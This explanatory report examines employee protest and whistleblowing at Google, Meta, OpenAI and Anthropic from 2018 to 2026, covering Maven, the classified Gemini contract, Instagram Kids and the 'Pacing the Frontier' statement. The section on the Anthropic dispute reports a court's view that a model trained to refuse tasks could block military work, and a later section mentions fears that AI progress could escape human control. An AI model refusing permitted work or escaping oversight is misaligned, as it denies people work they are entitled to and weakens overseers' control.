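Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had told staff at a meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published emails in which Black valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven. She also described the project as directly related to the Pentagon's plans to move to the cloud. These included JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years that Google was considering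 bidding for.

The next day Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by Android Authority (2018).

The protest very probably caused this decision. In September 2017 the sales team expected the work to grow, but by June 2018 Google was giving it up, and Greene cited the backlash as the reason. The effect of the staff's pressure is harder to separate from that of the bad press, because staff leaks fed much of the coverage.

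Giving way also cost Google very little. Alphabet's 2017 revenue was about $111 billion, or $15 million roughly every 70 minutes. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 per cent of that. The contract had an end date, so Google could leave without breaking it. The staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it kept working on Maven for another nine months and then did not renew.

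### The AI Principles and what became of Maven

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications of AI that Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

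This promise was narrower than the one the staff had asked for. Google could argue that the principal purpose of truck-labeling software was only to identify trucks. Its executives also decided how to interpret the principles and could rewrite them without anyone else's consent. Still, the principles had some effect that October, when Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them. It also lacked some of the required certifications.

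Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company was taking over the work. The Intercept (2019) reported that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

The defence start-up Anduril joined Maven, and the data analysis company Palantir later became its main contractor. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion. The Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with multi-year funding, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the military now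 uses Maven to identify potential targets, and did so in the 2026 war with Iran. The protesters kept Google's engineers out of this work, but there is no sign that they slowed it for long.

The same summer, staff also opposed Dragonfly, a prototype search engine for China that would have omitted results censored by the Chinese government. It became public through a leak in August 2018. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more transparency and a say in ethical reviews, and several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. Google's privacy team also objected, because the Dragonfly engineers had used search data from a Google-owned Chinese website without the team's review. Google cut off the engineers' access to the data, which had largely halted the work by December, according to press reports. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had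 ended the project. Vice President Mike Pence and members of Congress had also attacked it, so staff opposition was not the only pressure on the company. Unlike the Maven petitioners, however, the privacy team could get the project cut off from something it needed.

### Google's return to military work

Google never gave up defence work altogether. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A year earlier Google and Amazon had begun supplying cloud computing and AI tools to Israel's government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google has maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. But *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest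 of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the project's customers included Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

On 16 April 2024, employees who opposed Nimbus held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor as head of the cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more in the following week. Google said all of them had disrupted the workplace, but the organizers said some had only been standing nearby. Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

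The dismissals do not prove that Google would have fired the people who signed the Maven letter, because a sit-in is more disruptive than a petition. But they removed about 50 of the employees most willing to take risks and gave the rest reason to wonder what Google would tolerate.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making them, Google deleted the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

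In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon had blacked out much of the contracts' text.

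That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service for all its personnel that ran on Gemini, Google's main AI model. In March 2026 Google added agents, programs that use the model to carry out tasks, for three million military and civilian staff. The eight ready-made agents did office work such as summarizing meeting notes and building budgets. All of this was unclassified, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said the same month that talks with Google about classified networks had already begun.

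### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

By then the Pentagon had moved to cut off Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for insisting on limits to military use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that companies should not dictate policy to the military in wartime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not give way. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hours later, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon.

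The government also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

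On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The conduct at issue was training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use its control of the model to block work the Pentagon considered necessary. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

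In this dispute, the company's own leaders wanted limits. It still affected the staff at Google, because it showed the consequences a company could face for doing what they were about to ask of Pichai. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any company that builds its own restrictions into a model it sells to the military.

### The letter and the contract of April 2026

In February about 800 Google employees and 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 27 April more than 580 Google employees wrote to Pichai about Google's talks with the Pentagon. The number of signatories passed 600 the same day and later reached about 1,000. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed. A third of the first signatories withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to The Next Web.

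The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work. Classified networks are not connected to the internet, so Google would not be able to see how the military was using Gemini. Google had proposed contract wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organizers replied that such wording could not be enforced, because Pentagon policy does not let outsiders control its AI systems. The signatories also asked Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

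Google signed within days. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". One clause states that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reported, citing The Information, that Google has no right "to control or veto" the government's decisions.

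Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the contract also requires Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against mass surveillance, while Google's gave none. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might weaken that guarantee.

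Managers told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that a separate memo about responsible AI did not mention the contract, and that some colleagues still did not know about the contract or the letter.

### The case for the contract

Google had reasonable arguments for working with the military. Hassabis and Manyika wrote in 2025 that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. If China's military uses the best AI it can get, an American military without comparable AI may be less able to deter a war. Anyone who accepts that the United States needs armed forces has to explain why they should not have good software. Much of what Google supplied before April 2026 was office software. Better image recognition could in principle help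 an analyst avoid mistaking a school bus for a military truck.

Staff opposition also raises the question of who should decide. Voters elect the president and Congress, and courts can review what the government does, whereas Google's engineers are unelected and about 99 per cent of Alphabet's staff did not sign the letter. Pentagon officials argued that the military should be able to use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so if Google had refused, the Pentagon would have lost one of several suppliers.

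These arguments are stronger against refusing all military work than against setting enforceable limits on it. "Lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, because government agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which may amount to mass surveillance. Voters and courts also find it hard to judge what the military does on secret networks.

Staff also objected on technical grounds. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, argued that current models were "not robust enough" for such uses. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan pointed out that Google had neither trained nor tested its general-purpose models specifically for this work. He conceded that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on a drone, but he worried that later, more capable models would be sold on the same terms, and that those terms would be hard to tighten once the Pentagon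 was used to them. IBTimes UK noted that nothing reported so far establishes that Google's models choose targets on their own.

### Why the staff lost in 2026

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | more than 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | nearly 5% | about 0.5% |
| Reported value to Google | $15 million over 18 months | up to $200 million under the July 2025 agreement |
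| What the Pentagon got | object detection in drone video | general-purpose AI models for any lawful purpose |
| Result | Google let the contract run out | Google signed |

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that Google had learned from 2018 and closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Staff had first heard of Maven on a mailing list. In 2026 they had fewer places to find out that they agreed with one another, which probably explains part of the fall in signatures.

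Layoffs had also made staff more cautious. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and Laura Nolan thought companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. This explanation fits DeepMind less well. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the staff, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because its researchers are so hard to replace.

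Rivals' contracts protected Google from criticism. In 2018 journalists could single out Google as the famous company that had joined Maven, although Amazon was doing some related work. In 2026 at least six companies, including Google, had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI had already taken much of the anger. The DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on. A staff campaign depends partly on the embarrassment it can cause, and Google had much less reason to be embarrassed than in 2018.

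Technology companies had expanded their military work since Trump's re-election in 2024, and his administration was willing to punish a company that resisted. Google could lose much more than one contract if the Pentagon treated it as it had treated Anthropic, because many of its cloud customers also work for the Defense Department. The Justice Department had also won two antitrust cases against Google, which gave the government another way to pressure the company, though there is no public evidence that it used the cases over this contract.

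Fear of reprisal cannot fully explain Google's change of direction, however. Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and agreed that July to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, all before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. That dispute more plausibly affected the final terms. Google had asked for its own limits but ended up with wording it could not enforce.

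Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so the $200 million contract was worth less than five hours of revenue. Google could easily have done without it, but the business that might follow had grown. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for a single group working on autonomous warfare.

In 2018, engineers could refuse to build the air gap or to work on Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same general-purpose model that Google sells to everyone else, so most DeepMind staff had no separate military task to refuse. A researcher who improved Gemini's planning, for example, also improved it for the Pentagon.

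Several of these causes probably combined. Well before 2026, Google's leaders had decided to compete for defence work, and the closed mailing lists, the dismissals and the rivals' contracts made that decision easier to carry out. The punishment of Anthropic then made it harder to reverse.

### Resignations and the union vote

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who worked on AI safety, had spent two months trying to prevent the contract. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he resigned in June and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director also left over the military contracts in June.

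Two more DeepMind employees, Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the contract and used up her sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". Google replied that it had a consistent process for reviewing government contracts, safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

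Fewer employees resigned publicly than in 2018, and Google did not change the contract. Liguori made some progress on a separate issue by publicizing a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff.

Others at DeepMind's London office tried to organize instead of leaving. In the spring, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, though Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's employees in general had not voted. The union members asked Google to recognize their union and another, Unite, as representing about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind staff around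 the world also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

On 20 May Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks, staff felt that managers were not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cited WIRED. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and those who did not.

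Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that UK law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions, so winning the ballot would not give them a veto over military contracts. DeepMind's managers argue that staff can negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects they work on. The organizers think their scarce skills would still give them influence beyond those subjects. As of 1 December 2026 they were preparing for the vote, which Steinhorn expected to cover about 1,200 people.

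## Frances Haugen's disclosures and the pause of Instagram for children

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal documents, whereas Google's protesters relied mostly on petitions and resignations. In 2021 she copied tens of thousands of pages, left the company, and gave the copies to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law. Facebook, which owned Instagram, paused work on a version of the app for children thirteen days after the *Journal* reported on Instagram and teenage girls.

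Haugen worked at Facebook on misinformation and then on counterespionage, not on Instagram or its planned version for children. Instagram's own researchers had studied the harm and had raised concerns inside the company before her disclosures.

### The plan and its critics

Instagram does not allow users under 13, but many children lie about their age to join. Facebook responded by planning a separate app for children aged 10 to 12, which the press called Instagram Kids. It would carry no ads, and children would need a parent's permission to use it. Parents would be able to see how long their children spent on it and control who could message or follow them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that this was safer than relying on an app to work out the age of children too young to have an ID.

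Facebook's plan for a children's Instagram leaked in March 2021, according to *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to defend the plan before Congress that month. A coalition of child-safety groups asked him to drop it in April, and 44 state attorneys general did the same in May. Several senators wrote that Facebook had a "clear record of failing to protect children on its platforms", as TRT World's *Instagram for kids suspended after uproar* reported. One such failure came in 2019, when a flaw in Messenger Kids, Facebook's chat app for under-13s, let children into group chats with strangers.

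Even so, Mosseri said in an interview shortly before the *Journal*'s story that the children's product was still in the works.

### How Haugen got the research out

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 on condition that she could work against misinformation, because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. After the 2020 election, Facebook broke up her team, Civic Integrity, and spread its work across other units. In *Whistleblower*, the CBS News transcript of her *60 Minutes* interview, she said she had watched "person after person after person" try to fix the company from inside and wear themselves out. She later told senators that most of her seven-person group had transferred or quit within the same six weeks. Their departures had changed nothing she could see, so she decided to take enough documents that nobody could doubt they were real.

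Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. That September her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, relying on a law that stops companies from forbidding staff to share internal documents with the agency. The *Wall Street Journal* published its Instagram story on 14 September.

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described five presentations that Instagram's researchers had given over 18 months. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it. Publicly, Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health, and Mosseri had said the app's effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the research in August, Facebook sent a six-page letter without it. Some of the researchers said they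 had struggled to get colleagues to see how serious their findings were, which one former researcher attributed to their "standing directly between people and their bonuses".

Facebook published a rebuttal on 26 September, and Mosseri announced the pause the next day. On 30 September the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Haugen gave her name on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to the same subcommittee on 5 October. The documents had therefore already affected Instagram Kids before the public knew who leaked them.

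### What the research measured

The most famous line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," came from a 2019 slide. The survey behind it asked Instagram users in six countries whether they had gone through certain hard experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Those who had were then asked about one of these experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse, or made no difference. The figure therefore means one in three of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and only a small part of the sample was asked that question.

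Facebook released two of the presentations, the six-country survey and an earlier study of British and American teenagers, with its own notes on every slide. The notes give the numbers behind the figures the *Journal* had quoted.

| Finding | Who it describes | Number of people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram made body image worse for one in three | Teenage girls who had reported a body-image problem in the past month | Fewer than 150 girls answered |
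| 6% in the US and 13% in the UK traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram | Excludes teenagers who said none of their problems had started there | About 16 had such thoughts and traced them to Instagram |
| Teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression | Teenagers recruited because they were struggling | 40 took part in focus groups |

These data are weak. If exactly 150 girls had answered the body-image question, about 48 would have said that Instagram made things worse and 33 that it made them better. Even in a random sample, which this was not, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. The 16 teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram were about 0.6 per cent of the 2,605 surveyed. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents' use of technology, told Michigan Public (2021) that results from large peer-reviewed studies were "mostly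 null".

Facebook's main objection was that the *Journal* had misread the research. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. She also complained that the *Journal* had not made clear that "one in three" applied only to girls with body-image problems. That was a little unfair, because Facebook's staff had written the slide's misleading headline, and the *Journal* had written that the slide summarized research on girls "who experience the issues". The *Journal* had also reported that some samples were small and that the researchers were unsure about cause and effect.

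CBS reported that 13.5 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse, but that figure almost certainly describes only girls who struggled with such thoughts. In Raychoudhury's figures, 38 per cent of those girls said Instagram helped and 49 per cent said it made no difference, which leaves about 13 per cent.

The weaknesses that Facebook listed also undermine its own defence. If a survey of what teenagers believe about Instagram cannot show that the app harms them, it cannot show that the app comforts lonely girls either. An app can also help most of its users and badly hurt a few. Mosseri had accepted something like this when he told the *Journal* that some of the problems might not be widespread but that their impact on people "may be huge". Both presentations that Facebook released dated from 2019. The surveys from 2021 that the *Journal* had described would have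 been much better evidence. In those, researchers matched the answers of tens of thousands of people to records of what each person had seen and for how long.

The published figures came from surveys of people aged 13 and over, older than the children Instagram Kids was for, so the research could not show that a supervised app without ads would harm a ten-year-old. It affected the dispute more indirectly. Facebook was asking parents and regulators to trust it with younger children, and the leak showed that it had kept its worries about teenagers from senators who had asked about them.

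### How much of the pause was Haugen's doing

The critics had pressed Facebook for six months without success. It paused the project within two weeks of the *Journal*'s story and three days before Davis was due to testify at a hearing that senators had called because of the *Journal*'s reporting. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* attributed the pause to the backlash over the story. In *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, Mosseri (2021) said the company wanted time to listen to parents, experts and regulators. They had been giving the company their views since the spring, so the leak better explains the timing.

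But Haugen's leak probably led to the pause only because critics had already campaigned against Instagram Kids. The documents were about teenagers on the existing app, and Facebook changed very little about that app in September 2021. Instead it paused Instagram Kids, which 44 attorneys general had already asked it to abandon. Without their letter and the senators', the same story might have led to a hearing and some new settings for teenagers, while work on Instagram Kids continued quietly. The unknown person behind the March leak also deserves some of the credit, because that leak let critics object before the app had any users.

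The company also gave up little by pausing Instagram Kids, which had no customers or advertising. Zuckerberg controlled more than 55 per cent of the shareholder votes, according to Haugen's testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), so he could make or reverse such a concession without anyone else's approval.

Mosseri wrote that building the app was "the right thing to do" and that critics would be wrong to take the pause as an admission that it was a bad idea. Senator Ed Markey replied that a pause was "insufficient" and that Facebook must abandon the project, as PetaPixel's *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development of Instagram for Kids* (2021) reported. Haugen expected the project to return. She told senators that Facebook needed the next generation of users in order to keep growing, and that she would be "amazed" if they were not having the same conversation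 a year later.

She seems to have been wrong about that. There is no public sign that the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, ever resumed the project, so the pause now looks like a cancellation.

It is harder to say whether the pause left children better off, because many stayed on the ordinary app. One senator said at the October hearing that Facebook had recently deleted 600,000 accounts belonging to under-13s. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that tens of thousands of under-13s were using Instagram and that staff had no targets for finding them (Gupta, 2026, *Instagram uses 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on under‑13 users' safety*). Some of those children might have moved to a supervised version, but children whose parents had kept them off Instagram might also have joined it.

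### Teen accounts, later whistleblowers and the trials

Meta applied parental supervision, the part of Instagram Kids that Mosseri had promised to keep, to teenagers instead. In September 2024 it introduced teen accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message a teenager. By April 2026 Instagram was placing all under-18s in a setting modelled on films rated for ages 13 and over, which they could not leave without a parent's permission, according to Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). An earlier response to the criticism, a 2021 feature called "Take a Break" that reminded users to stop scrolling, had lower uptake than Mosseri had hoped, and he told a court that he wished Instagram had fixed it sooner, according to Michigan Public (2026).

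Other insiders followed Haugen. On the day she testified, Béjar, then a consultant to Instagram, emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey in which about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. He testified to the Senate in 2023. In September 2025, current and former Meta staff told Congress that the company had restricted research into children's safety in its virtual-reality products.

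In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. Private plaintiffs sued as well. In a Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman blamed Instagram and Google's YouTube for years of mental health problems. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Boss Grilled at Trial Over Profit Versus Youth Safety* (2026) described the case as a critical test for thousands of others. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

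The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, that August, with Béjar as the first witness. It ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay 48 states $18 billion over ten years. Meta must also limit under-18s in the United States to two hours a day, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., hide "like" counts, and let outside auditors check how well it detects users' ages (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). The payments come to about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

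The time limits go well beyond anything Meta offered in 2021. Hiding "likes" may do little, since researchers found no change in teenagers' overall well-being when Instagram tested it in a pilot called Project Daisy. Executives still released it as an option in May 2021, after arguing that parents and the press would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Béjar called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that it lets Meta define harm and does not address what Instagram recommends to teenagers.

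Haugen's disclosures contributed to the settlement, but it is hard to say how much. The attorneys general were already worried about Instagram in the spring of 2021, and by 2026 they had years of documents and sworn testimony of their own. They learned from her leak what kind of research existed, which gave them good reason to demand the rest.

### Whether Meta now studies harm less

Facebook had told the senators in August 2021 that it kept its research confidential "to promote frank and open dialogue" among staff. This argument was convenient for a company that did not want to hand over the research, but it also implied that exposure would make staff more guarded, which was at least partly right.

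Mosseri, the executive responsible, testified in Oakland that after the leak Instagram moved the people doing sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and cut other employees' access to it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Before the leak, researchers had posted at least some of their work on an internal message board, where an employee from an unrelated team could copy it. Meta had in effect introduced compartmentalization, as the army had in the Manhattan Project, which left much less material within reach of an employee in Haugen's position.

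Staff who went to Congress in 2025 said that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. According to them, the company encouraged researchers either to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep their findings out of court, or to describe the findings more vaguely. Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

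The number of studies does not settle the matter, because 180 cautious studies may reveal less than a single frank one. Francesco Fogu, a product design director at Instagram, acknowledged at the Oakland trial that data on teenagers' safety had been removed from a slide for a 2023 presentation to the app's leaders. Mosseri rejected the claim that Instagram had suppressed information about risks, according to exchange4media's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri defends Meta’s teen safety record in addiction trial* (2026).

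It is not clear that Meta does less research on harm than it did before 2021, because nobody outside the company has a count of its studies from before and after. There is stronger evidence that fewer employees can see the results, and there are credible claims that researchers learned to write them down less plainly. Facebook's own notes on the leaked slides repeatedly criticized staff for headlines that sounded too much like findings of harm, which would have shown researchers what wording to avoid.

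## Staff objections at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, threatened to resign because they wanted the board to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Within days it did. That protest was not an attempt to stop a dangerous project, but since then staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies have more often objected to how fast or how carelessly their employers work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of that work, though it is hard to tell how much the objections contributed.

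### The letter for Sam Altman

OpenAI's board existed partly to restrain the company. It governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to make advanced AI benefit humanity, whatever investors wanted. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article in *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's directors had found that Altman was not forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had told three of the directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least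 as well as people.

The staff knew almost none of this. In a letter on 20 November, they said they would leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed the letter too. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, under pressure from employees and investors, as Fortune (2025) reported. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

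The employees' threat to leave met both conditions of the formal model of exit and voice, because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion might have collapsed.

The most powerful staff action at any AI company so far made the company's leader more secure. It certainly weakened the board as a safety check, because any later board would know that dismissing a popular chief executive might provoke a staff revolt. But the directors had hardly explained themselves, and many signatories may simply have thought them incompetent. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of the products.

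### Departures and the "Right to Warn"

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but according to later press reports the team never got it. By August, at least eight other researchers had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder (Fortune, 2024).

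Leike went to Anthropic, where he could continue the same research, but OpenAI lost one of the few senior people who had argued with its leaders about safety. Hirschman worried about this drawback of exit.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company required departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the agreement to Vox, and OpenAI abandoned the practice. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signers asked AI companies to give up such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public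 after internal channels had failed. Later bills to protect AI whistleblowers addressed some of the same concerns.

The 13 signatories wanted conditions under which someone could safely ask a company to stop or delay a project, but they did not ask any company to do so themselves.

Staff who resigned from AI companies in early 2026 had different motives, although press reports often list their departures together. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware work, resigned soon afterwards amid the dispute over the company's Pentagon contract,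 according to Gizmodo.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group made a joint request in a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At its launch, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed it, and the number soon rose to 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to having AI systems do much of the work of producing better AI systems. Progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

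The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI systems. They did not ask for an immediate halt or slowdown. Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down to exist if the technology outran the people building it. Such tools might include ways to check that a rival in another country had slowed down, since a company or government that could not check would have little reason to hold back itself.

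The organizers did not publish a count of signatories by company. The first 20 names on their list give some idea of who signed, though the organizers presumably put the best-known people first.

| Employer | Names among the first 20 | Including |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
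| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

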